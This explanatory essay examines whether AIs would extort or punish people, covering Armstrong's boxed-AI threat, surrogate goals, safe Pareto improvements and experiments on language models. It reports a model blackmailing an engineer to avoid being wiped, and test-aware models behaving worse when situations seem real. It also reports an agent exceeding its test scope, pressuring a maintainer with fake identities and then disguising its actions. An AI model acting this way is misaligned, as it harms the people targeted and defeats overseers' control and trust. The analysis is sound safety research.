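In 2010, before Roko's post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described such a threat on LessWrong. An AI confined to a computer can communicate only by text with its guard, Dave, who can release it. The AI tells Dave that unless he does, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. In case Dave doesn't care about copies, it adds that they will all relive his last five minutes exactly, including this conversation, and that it will torture only those who refuse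 to release it. It then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

These copies share Dave's experience of making the decision, as Elga's argument about Dr. Evil requires. If Dave is the original, the AI can't torture him for refusing, but if he is a copy, it can. If he thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the copies exist, his chance of being one is at most 1 in 10,000, and refusing exposes him to at most 0.1 years of expected torture, or about five weeks. That is enough to worry a selfish person. But Dave is probably the original, and an AI that makes such threats would be dangerous to release. If there is even a 1% chance that it would torture him for a thousand years once free, releasing it exposes him to about ten years of expected torture.

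Dave can also investigate the threat, unlike someone who has only read about the basilisk. Engineers can check how much computing power the machine has and what it has been running. The AI couldn't make perfect copies of him unless somebody had given it a detailed scan of his brain.

The AI still needs a reason to carry out the threat. Torturing copies after Dave has refused doesn't open the box, though it might help if the AI could show him the results and ask again. If he switches the machine off, it can't torture anyone. Switching it off might come too late if the AI ran the copies before it spoke to him and has already tortured the ones that refused. But the AI would then know from the copies how Dave was going to answer, and if nearly all of them refused, it would have little reason to make the threat.

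Another version of the threat doesn't need copies that resemble Dave. The AI says that if the real guard refuses, it will simulate a million guards in the same position and torture them all, whatever they choose. An evidential decision theorist who expects guards to choose alike would treat their own refusal as evidence that the real guard refused too. There would then be a million simulated guards and one real one, so anyone refusing would almost certainly be simulated. Releasing the AI would be evidence that nobody was simulated. The theorist therefore releases it, although the choice can't turn a simulated guard into a real one. This is the same mistake as paying the researcher who only delivers news about a scandal.

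A confined AI could also threaten someone without simulating anybody. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing large-scale suffering, imagines an AI that demands an internet connection from an engineer and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it escapes some other way. Baumann doubts that the AI could make this threat credible, since it would have no reason to hurt the engineer after taking over. The threat clearly fails if the engineer can destroy the AI, unless a later version of the same system might carry it out. Even so, Baumann suspects that a superintelligence could probably make most unprepared people give in.

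### Extortion in bargaining

In Baumann's simplest example, two people have $10,000 each. One of them, the threatener, can spend $500 to press a button that destroys all the other's money, and demands $1,000 not to press it. If the target gives in with probability *p* and the threatener always presses the button after a refusal, the threat earns the threatener an average of 1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive when *p* is above a third. The target does better to give in if the chance that the threatener will press the button after a refusal is above 10%.

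The target might have a button too. Suppose it destroys $2,000 of the threatener's money and costs the target $1,000 to use. If the target is certain to retaliate, the threat becomes much less attractive:

| | Threatener loses if the target refuses | Target loses by refusing | Threat pays if the target gives in more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retaliation | $500 | $10,000 | 33% |
| Certain retaliation | $2,500 | $11,000 | 71% |

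Baumann suggests that the possibility of retaliation, including prosecution, may be a main reason extortion is fairly rare in human societies. An AI that became much more powerful than everyone else would have less to fear from retaliation.

The payoffs also depend on who else learns what happened. A reputation for ruthlessness may help a threatener with later targets but drive away potential trading partners. Baumann expects such a reputation to hurt the threatener overall in most cases, though he isn't sure. A target who pays $1,000 may attract further threats and end up losing much more.

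It is less clear whom better prediction would help. Neither Tennenholtz's theorem nor Baumann's analysis settles whether threats would succeed between AIs that can read each other's programs. When only one side can predict the other, the side that can't may even have an advantage. An AI that could read a human's intentions would see if the human had firmly resolved to refuse, but the human couldn't see what the AI had resolved to do.

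Capable AIs would still have a reason to avoid carrying out threats, since doing so leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. But they could misjudge each other. Suppose only 5% of those who demand $1,000 would press the button and the rest are bluffing. A target who can't tell them apart should refuse, because refusing loses $500 on average and giving in costs $1,000. One refusal in 20 then ends with the target losing everything. This happens only if both sides are mistaken, because a serious threatener who knew the target would refuse would not have made the threat.

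Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. A bluffer has reason to make the same claims as someone who means the threat, and a target that might give in has reason to say it never would. AIs might get around this by letting each other inspect their programs, but they might also race to commit themselves before any inspection happens.

Some of the reassurance about the basilisk may not apply to threats that need no influence on the past. Wei Dai commented on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that he was "pretty worried" about what would happen once advanced AI existed, whether or not it shared human values. Human ignorance about superintelligences would offer no protection when the AIs were dealing with each other. Dai also thinks that fully understanding the issue requires solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's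 help.

An AI that cares about people might be especially easy to threaten. A rival could create simulated people on its own computers and threaten to harm them unless the AI handed over resources. This threat would have no effect on an AI that wanted only to make paperclips. Making new paperclips and melting them wouldn't hurt that AI much, so a rival would probably have to attack the paperclips the AI already had. People could therefore suffer from a threat aimed at an AI acting on their behalf, even if they had never heard of acausal extortion.

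Dai's point removes one reason for thinking such threats impossible, but it isn't evidence that AIs would make them. Baumann identifies factors that would make extortion more or less attractive, most of which depend on how people design AI systems and how many powerful ones there are. He gives no probability that advanced AIs would extort each other or carry out their threats.

### Surrogate goals

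If people can't rule out threats, they might still make them less harmful. One way is to give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that threats will target instead of something that matters. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with reducing future suffering, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann named the idea "surrogate goals" the following year, and Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently.

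Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes an agent that strongly wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist could then threaten to make the sphere instead of killing someone. The agent might still pay, but if it refused, the extortionist would only make a harmless sphere.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. An AI agent makes decisions for a business owner. A rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless the owner leaves a local market. The owner tells his agent to treat the rival burning $100 as just as bad as the rival spending it on the advertisements.

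Suppose that leaving the market would cost the owner $300 and gain the rival $300, and that the advertisements would do $1,000 of damage. The agent gives in 60% of the time, and the rival always carries out the threat if it refuses. The threat to run advertisements is worth 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100, or $140, to the rival. The owner's expected loss is 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 1,000, or $580. Here is how that compares with a threat to burn money:

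| Threat | Chance the agent gives in | Rival's expected gain | Owner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run advertisements | 60% | $140 | $580 |
| Burn $100 | 60% | $140 | $180 |
| Burn $100 | 61% | $144 | $183 |
| Burn $100 | 20% | −$20 | $60 |

If the agent responds to both threats in the same way, the rival gains just as much by threatening to burn money as by threatening advertisements, so the rival has no reason to switch to the harmless threat. A switch would reduce the owner's expected loss by $400. The owner could give the rival a reason to switch by having the agent give in to the harmless threat 61% of the time, which adds only $3 to his expected loss. But if the agent realised that burning money was harmless and gave in only 20% of the time, the rival would go back to threatening advertisements.

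Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a place in its business directory, or else it will spread rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money. Training the model further on examples worked about as well as a three-step procedure in which a model checks for a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Both methods did far better than instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal, and the three-step procedure had the fewest side effects.

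The researchers first had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour. In early trials, some models seemed unwilling to give in to any threat, while even strong models often gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers trained a version of GPT-3.5, which is now several years old. Their main test measured how the target responds, so it doesn't show that a threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

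### Objections to surrogate goals

A threatener has to believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate. Once it does, the agent has a reason to hide this, since anyone who finds out could use it for extortion. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the surrogate goal before adopting it. People could also build the goal into an AI from the start, and other AIs might be able to verify it by simulating the system.

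What a threatener would lose by carrying out a threat is harder to deal with, because it is often private information. This is the first obstacle Baumann describes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) mathematically models a threatener who knows better than the target how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance because of how third parties would react.

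In the business example, suppose another rival could run the same advertisements for $20. Threatening to run them is then worth 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 20, or $172, to that rival. For the rival to prefer threatening to burn $100, the agent would have to give in to that threat more than 68% of the time, which would make extortion more profitable for every other rival too. If the agent knew this rival's costs, it could instead care about the burning of $20, but the rival may not want to reveal them.

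A threatener might also threaten the original goal and the surrogate together, to put as much pressure on the agent as possible. Baumann responds by making the surrogate open-ended, so that a larger sphere is worse than a smaller one. A threatener who wanted to increase the pressure could then threaten a larger sphere without adding a death threat. Whether they would depends on the resources each threat requires.

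Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal wouldn't want to keep it. The agent now cares about platinum spheres, so it has reason to adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, or to delete the first so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its goals as they are, though he admits it isn't clear how to build this in. An agent that follows updateless decision theory might not have to change its goals, because it will respond to threats involving the spheres if that is the best policy for protecting what it originally valued.

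If everyone in a family wants one member to survive but each has a different surrogate goal, an extortionist can still put pressure on them all at once by threatening that person's life. Surrogate goals can also cause problems outside extortion. For example, an agent that wants to prevent money from being burned might waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. Baumann suggests making the surrogate goal matter only when someone uses it in a threat, but the agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is hard to do reliably.

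Even a perfect surrogate goal wouldn't stop extortion. The business owner in the example still loses $180 each time a rival threatens him, and the rival becomes richer.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, no matter how the players would have acted without it. Such a change is useful when two sides can't agree on what would happen without a deal. If each driver in a game of Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will accept an even compromise.

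In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) construct an agreement for a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second player 0, whatever the first player does. The second player always does better by swerving, so they would not normally concede.

Under the agreement, each player secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the two notes determine what they will actually do. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they choose at random between both daring and both swerving, with a 5/12 chance of both daring. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's:

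| Choices | Original game | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players' incentives are therefore the same as before, and each has reason to write down what they would have done in the original game. They don't have to agree on who would have won. A player who would have got 5 still gets 5, and every lower payoff improves.

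The guarantee depends on players treating the two games alike. If both would have swerved in the original game but write "dare" in the new one because a crash seems less terrible, they each get −2 instead of 3. Both players must also be able to bind themselves to the agreement, which in this case requires them to transfer payoffs. AIs might find this easier than people do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) shows how programs could renegotiate, if both allow it, to replace a wasteful outcome with one that is at least as good for each player. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments on randomly generated games, safe improvements were available substantially more often when players could pay each other than with earlier methods.

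### Comparing the burdens

The seven premises behind the basilisk look quite different when the threatener already exists:

| What the argument needs | The basilisk | Armstrong's confined AI | Extortion between AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI with the necessary abilities | It must find or reconstruct people from its past | It must copy the guard's mind | Each must be able to harm something the other values |
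| Something to gain | Earlier or likelier creation | Release | Resources or concessions |
| A policy that bears on people who predicted it | Required | Not required if it can still persuade the guard | Not required if reputation or a commitment device works |
| Beliefs that depend on what the AI would do | Required without any contact | The guard can question the AI and inspect the machine | The AIs can exchange evidence and may read each other's programs |
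| A target who gives in | Enough people before the AI exists | One guard | Some of the AIs it threatens |
| A reason to punish instead of bluffing | Required | Required | Required, but later dealings could supply it |
| Harm to a copy counts as harm to the person | Required if the person has died | Required, unless the guard fears being a copy or cares about copies | Not required |

Of these threats, extortion between AIs needs the least evidence. An AI that follows causal decision theory could make and carry out such threats, and its target could have ordinary evidence that the AI was serious. Armstrong's case depends on a boxed AI being able to copy a human mind. The threat to kill the engineer doesn't require that ability, but the AI must convince him that it would bother to kill him after escaping.

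Someone who predicts extortion between AIs still has to show that powerful AIs with conflicting goals would coexist and that threats would gain them more than trade would. To predict serious harm, they also have to show that AIs would sometimes carry out their threats. Researchers can study parts of this in existing systems and test remedies, as Oesterheld and colleagues did.

Stronger evidence of extortion between AIs would do little to support the basilisk, because the argument would still need a link between an AI's policy and decisions people made before that AI existed.

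## What the behaviour of AI systems shows

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, but researchers can give existing AI systems an opportunity to threaten someone and record what they do. Most of these systems are language models, which first learn to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text and are then trained to act as assistants. Developers call a language model an "agent" if it can send emails, run programs or browse the web by itself.

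### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of behaviour would bear on whether a future AI would punish people for what they did before it existed.

| Behaviour | What it would make more likely | How far it would carry over to a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A system threatens people when it has leverage over them | AIs will use threats to pursue their goals | Somewhat, if later systems have similar goals and training |
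| It pays to punish someone after a threat has failed | AIs will follow through instead of bluffing | Somewhat, unless it expected a later benefit that a superintelligence wouldn't need |
| It pays to punish when nothing can come of it | AIs will be vengeful, or will keep to a policy at a loss | Very little until researchers know why it does this |
| It punishes only people who could predict its policy | AIs will treat their policy as influencing those who predict it | Further, if more capable systems do it more consistently |

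Threats alone would be weak evidence for the basilisk, because an AI with almost any goal might threaten someone who can still change their mind. Suppose today's systems were 90% likely to make threats if a future AI was going to punish people for the past, and 80% likely if it wasn't. Seeing threats would then multiply the odds of such punishment by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, while seeing none would halve them (0.1 ÷ 0.2).

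Seeing a system punish someone after a failed threat would be more informative, but only if punishing used up something the system wanted and could not benefit it later. Otherwise, it might be building a reputation or trying to make the target give in next time. Even a system that punished in the last round of a game, with nobody watching, might just have learned a habit of revenge from human writing.

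An experiment could test whether a system acts as if its policy influences those who predict it. Another program decides whether to help the system. In half the trials, the program forecasts how the system would respond to a refusal by studying the system's record in hundreds of similar games. In the other half, it bases the forecast only on a fixed description that someone wrote before the system existed. The program then refuses to help. The system is told where the forecast came from and that no more games will follow, and it can punish the program at a loss to itself.

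| Forecast from the system's record | Forecast from a fixed description | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes | Punishes | Revenge, habit or confusion |
| Punishes | Doesn't punish | It treats its policy as influencing those who can really predict it |
| Doesn't punish | Doesn't punish | It considers only later effects, or is unwilling to punish |

A system that punished only when the forecast came from its record would support one of the premises of the basilisk argument that is hardest to support. But such a system would not punish forum readers, since they have only a description that somebody wrote before the AI existed.

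### Blackmail to avoid being replaced

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. In its best-known scenario, a model handles email for a fictional organisation. The emails reveal that a man called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of a model whose assigned goal was to serve American interests. The model reasoned that it couldn't serve them after being wiped, and that using the affair against Kyle was the most effective way to stop him. It acknowledged that this might be blackmail but called it an ethical grey area.

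Anthropic's shorter post, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The Jerusalem Post, citing TechCrunch, adds that these models often disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm and behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real.

These results show that AI systems sometimes threaten people. Models that had a goal and leverage over the person about to stop them often used that leverage. The results also fit the view that an AI may try to survive in order to achieve its goal. But the threat has an ordinary causal purpose, because Kyle can still cancel the wipe and the model can communicate its demand to him.

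The percentages measure how often models blackmail Kyle, not how often they would expose his affair if he refused. Researchers could measure follow-through by adding one more message in which Kyle says the wipe will go ahead whatever the model does, so that exposing him would gain the model nothing.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues tested ways to achieve this. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three scenarios in which it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations only reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced the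 dilemma and the AI gave advice worked just as well.

A model that scores zero on the blackmail test may still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training scenarios. Anthropic didn't train its later models on such scenarios, but they may have learned about the test from published accounts. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests may miss harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, but this is the company's general judgement of its own product, not a result about blackmail.

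Blackmail still occurs in tests of other companies' models. *TrustMI* (October 2026), a study of how far assistants trust their users, includes results for the blackmail scenario on six openly available models. Qwen 3.5 27B, which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), blackmailed in 76% of runs, while the other five models never did. The figures correspond to about 25 runs per model, so a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of up to about 13%. The researchers lowered the Qwen model's rate to as little as 8% and raised it to as much as 92% by adjusting its internal activity.

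Some of the smaller models may have scored zero because they didn't notice the opportunity to blackmail. But Llama 3.1 70B also never blackmailed, and it is more than twice as large as the Qwen model that usually did, so how developers train a model seems to matter more than its size.

### Stories about hostile AI

Kutasov and colleagues think that the blackmail came mainly from a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and included very few examples of a model acting by itself. They suggest that a model in an unfamiliar situation relies on what its original training text led it to expect of an AI, and science fiction is full of AIs that resist being switched off. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to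 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

To test this explanation, the researchers trained models on stories that showed an AI behaving well but weren't specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of these stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that such text can change behaviour, but not that hostile stories caused the blackmail.

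Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the cause more directly. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They then asked each version what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios. Each offered a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one that would help the AI pursue ends of its own, for example by avoiding shutdown. For some of the scenarios, the researchers had added matching documents to the training text of two of the versions. Here is how often each version chose the misaligned action:

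| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers, but adding more hostile examples had only a small effect, which didn't extend to new scenarios. The researchers then trained all four versions further to act as assistants, and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. After this, the version with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary version 34%. The version with extra hostile examples did better than the ordinary one, although other ways of adding hostile text caused lasting harm. The percentages come from a small model answering questions with two options, so they don't show how often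 a large model would take such actions.

Retellings of the basilisk are also text about a hostile AI, and developers may well train models on them, so a defender of the argument could say that each retelling makes a punishing AI slightly more likely. The rates Tice and colleagues report don't show what stories about punishment would do, because they combine deception, power-seeking and other behaviour. Any effect of the retellings would be ordinary causation, running from the text to the AI. The basilisk argument requires influence in the other direction, from the AI's policy to what people believed before it existed.

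An AI that learned from stories to punish people would do so because of its training, even if it gained nothing. People who worried about this wouldn't have to help build the AI they feared, because they could instead write about well-behaved AIs or leave stories about AIs punishing people out of the training text.

### Pressure on real people

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had targeted real people during one of its evaluations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network but also had access to the internet. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 of the runs, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6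 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

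AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task. It pressured the maintainer, who could still approve the code, and when that failed, it looked for another way. AISI doesn't mention any attempt to harm the maintainer for refusing. An agent pursuing only its task would be expected to behave this way, since hurting the maintainer wouldn't have got the code approved. But the episode is a poor test of whether an AI would carry out its threats, because AISI doesn't describe a threat that the agent could have carried out.

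The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go outside the intended scope to solve the challenge, though it also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

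A case from February 2026 looks more like retaliation. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an account that Mossdorf's *WTF* describes as an AI agent's persona. A post on the agent's website then attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of gatekeeping. In the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

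Shambaugh read the post as pressure to change his mind and accept the code, which he could still have done. It might instead have been punishment for rejecting the code, and the post alone isn't enough to tell which. Either way, it differs from the punishment in the basilisk. Nobody reports that the agent threatened Shambaugh before he decided, so there was no failed threat to carry out, and publishing a post uses almost none of an agent's resources.

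The agent's owner, whom nobody has identified, may also have written the post or told the agent to write it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and points out that people had posed as AIs on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

### Paying to punish

Economists study costly punishment with public goods games. In a standard version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so contributing one gains the group 1.6 but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off. In some versions, players can then spend tokens to reduce others' earnings. Punishing free-riders can make them contribute more in later rounds, but in the last round the punisher loses tokens with no later contributions to gain.

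Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in 2002 that people would pay to punish free-riders they would never meet again. Language models learn from text written by people, so a defender of the basilisk might expect the models to do the same.

Language models don't always play economic games as people do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a public goods game with versions of Qwen 2.5 ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Unlike people, the models didn't revise their beliefs about the other players as the game went on. Human players gradually contribute less, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and didn't fall in a round the models had been told was the last.

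Teo concludes that the models apply a style of play suited to the general type of game, without working out what to do in their current position. If so, even a model that did punish in the last round might have done so without taking into account that punishing could no longer benefit it. The study is a working draft, and newer systems may behave differently from the old family of models it covers.

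In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent seemed to retaliate against its opponent. The game's payoffs are those of a market where two sellers each decide how much to produce. If both hold back, each produces 3.75. In round 6 the researchers had the opponent raise its output to 5.625, and the agent responded by producing 5. The researchers interpret this as punishment.

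In the paper, the agent's profit is 15*x*₁ − *x*₁² − *x*₁*x*₂, where *x*₁ is its own output and *x*₂ is the opponent's. When the opponent produces 5.625, the agent's profit is highest, at 21.97, if it produces about 4.69. It produced 5 and earned 21.88, so it gave up about 0.1. If the opponent's profit has the same form, the agent's extra output reduced that profit by about 1.76.

This meets a strict definition of costly punishment, but the agent may simply have stopped cooperating and returned to ordinary competition. Five is also the game's standard equilibrium, the output at which neither seller could gain by changing only its own decision. More rounds were to come, and when the opponent cut its output to 2.5 in the next round, the agent went back to 3.75. The paper also reports that the agent's concern for the other player declined as the end of the game approached and vanished when no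 future cooperation was left to enforce. This is evidence against punishment with no future benefit, though the result is mainly about generosity.

In many other experiments, models that appear to retaliate sacrifice nothing by doing so. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet adjusted strongly to opponents that always defected, while DeepSeek-R1 defected in the prisoner's dilemma whatever its opponent did. Defecting always yields a higher payoff in that game, so neither model gave anything up to hurt its opponent.

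AIs can also harm each other for reasons other than punishment. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation in which researchers told some agents to care only about their own survival and reproduction. When food was scarce, one of these agents decided that another of the same type was its most dangerous rival and attacked it without provocation, reducing its health from 20 points to 14. The victim never hit back and spent its turns trying to negotiate joint hunts with other agents. They ignored it and later killed the attacker.

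*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also lets models spend their own resources to punish or reward other players, and it mainly finds that models trained to reason at length tend to free-ride. A player who free-rides on others' contributions has the same reason to leave the punishing to others. If more reasoning makes models more selfish in this way, it should also make them less likely to punish when punishing doesn't benefit them. This would not apply to an AI that punished because it thought a policy of punishing was profitable.

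### Choosing a theory of choice

Such an AI would probably need to follow a logical decision theory, and several studies have examined which decision theories language models favour. Epoch AI describes DTBench, a set of 537 questions, most of them written by Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test how well a model understands situations like Newcomb's problem. The other 130 are about the model's own view, for example on whether to take one box.

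In 2024 Oesterheld and others found that models with a better understanding of decision theory, and more capable models in general, were more likely to take one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* summarises this finding and reports an informal test from early 2026, in which the leading models all took one box. They also chose to smoke in a puzzle where smoking is harmless but a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the gene, so evidential decision theory seems to advise against it. A logical decision theory would recommend both taking one box and smoking.

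DTBench is poorly suited to distinguishing evidential from logical decision theories because it scores attitudes only as evidential or causal. A commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* examined the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. The commenter judged that the two kinds of theory gave the same answer to 13 of them and different answers to only two. The distinction matters because an evidential decision theorist who already knows that someone refused has no reason to punish them, whereas an updateless one might.

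*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a post from August 2026, reports that when asked more directly, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 attempts. This gives some support to the premise that a capable AI would treat its policy as influencing those who predict it. But the models may have learned this answer from the many online discussions of these theories, and a model that endorses a theory may not follow it when something is at stake.

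Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, examined models' choices instead of their opinions. Nine models played the prisoner's dilemma after receiving a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to the other player. Without a score, all the modern models defected nearly every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%.

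Many of the models treated the score as the probability *b* that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the payoffs from the earlier version of the dilemma, cooperating is then worth 10*b* dollars. Defecting is worth $1, because the other player defects either way. Cooperating is therefore better when *b* is above 0.1. GPT-5.4 mini instead defected at every score, usually reasoning that it couldn't control the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the score was 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. With only ten attempts at each score, these percentages are rough.

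Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. This helps the basilisk's defenders, because it suggests an AI might act on a connection that doesn't exist. An AI that wrongly believed its policy had influenced forum readers might punish them for nothing. However, the models relied on a number they were given, and a superintelligence would have far better ways to check whether the connection was real.

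The players in these experiments also face the same choice as each other, unlike the AI and the people in the basilisk. A model that cooperates with its copy might not punish someone who has already refused, and the published results on similarity don't include a case where a model faces that decision.

Training can also make a model favour these theories less. In the August post, researchers had Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got 0. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers matched each attempt against others at the same problem and reinforced choices that earned more than average. If a fraction *p* of the other attempts cooperate, cooperating earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and defecting earns 2*p*. Defecting always earns one point more, so the training encouraged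 it, even though mutual cooperation earns more than mutual defection.

After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On DTBench, about a third of the answers that had favoured only evidential decision theory switched to favouring only causal decision theory. The researchers chose an artificially simple setting to make the effect easy to see, and they don't know how large it would be in commercial training. But if developers train future AIs by having them compete, they could produce a superintelligence that follows causal decision theory and sees no point in punishing people for the past.

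### From existing systems to a superintelligence

How far these results apply to a superintelligence depends on what caused the behaviour. If having a goal and enough intelligence leads an AI to blackmail people, a superintelligence will probably do it too, but if the behaviour comes from particular training data, the next model may not share it. The fall in Claude's blackmail rate from 96% to zero suggests that training matters a great deal.

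The improvement may not carry over to more capable models either. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how well their methods work on such models, and they describe aligning superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem. Tests also become harder to interpret as models improve, because a more capable model is more likely to recognise a test. If it behaves worse when it believes a situation is real, as some models did in 2025, a good score may show only that it recognised the test.

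A superintelligence would also be in a different position from the models tested. The model in the blackmail scenario had access only to email, and Kyle was about to wipe it, so it had few ways to protect itself. An AI that had already taken control would have many alternatives to threatening people, so the tests could exaggerate how often it would make threats. But people can switch off or retrain existing systems, which gives those systems reasons for restraint that a superintelligence might lack.

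Someone who thinks a superintelligence would punish people could still argue for it from these results. Some models threaten people when they have a goal and leverage. Humans punish each other even when doing so leaves them worse off, and models learn from human writing. Some of the most capable models endorse a decision theory under which an agent's policy can influence those who predict it. A superintelligence might have all of these traits.

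The evidence for the three traits comes from different systems in different situations, and the evidence for punishing at a loss comes almost entirely from people. Existing systems have made threats to get something they could still obtain, which doesn't show that they would punish someone when they had nothing left to gain. Even a superintelligence with all three traits would have reason to punish forum readers only if it were vengeful or believed that its policy had affected what those readers expected. Researchers can look for both tendencies in existing models by giving a model the last move after a person refuses, and by varying whether that person could have predicted the move.
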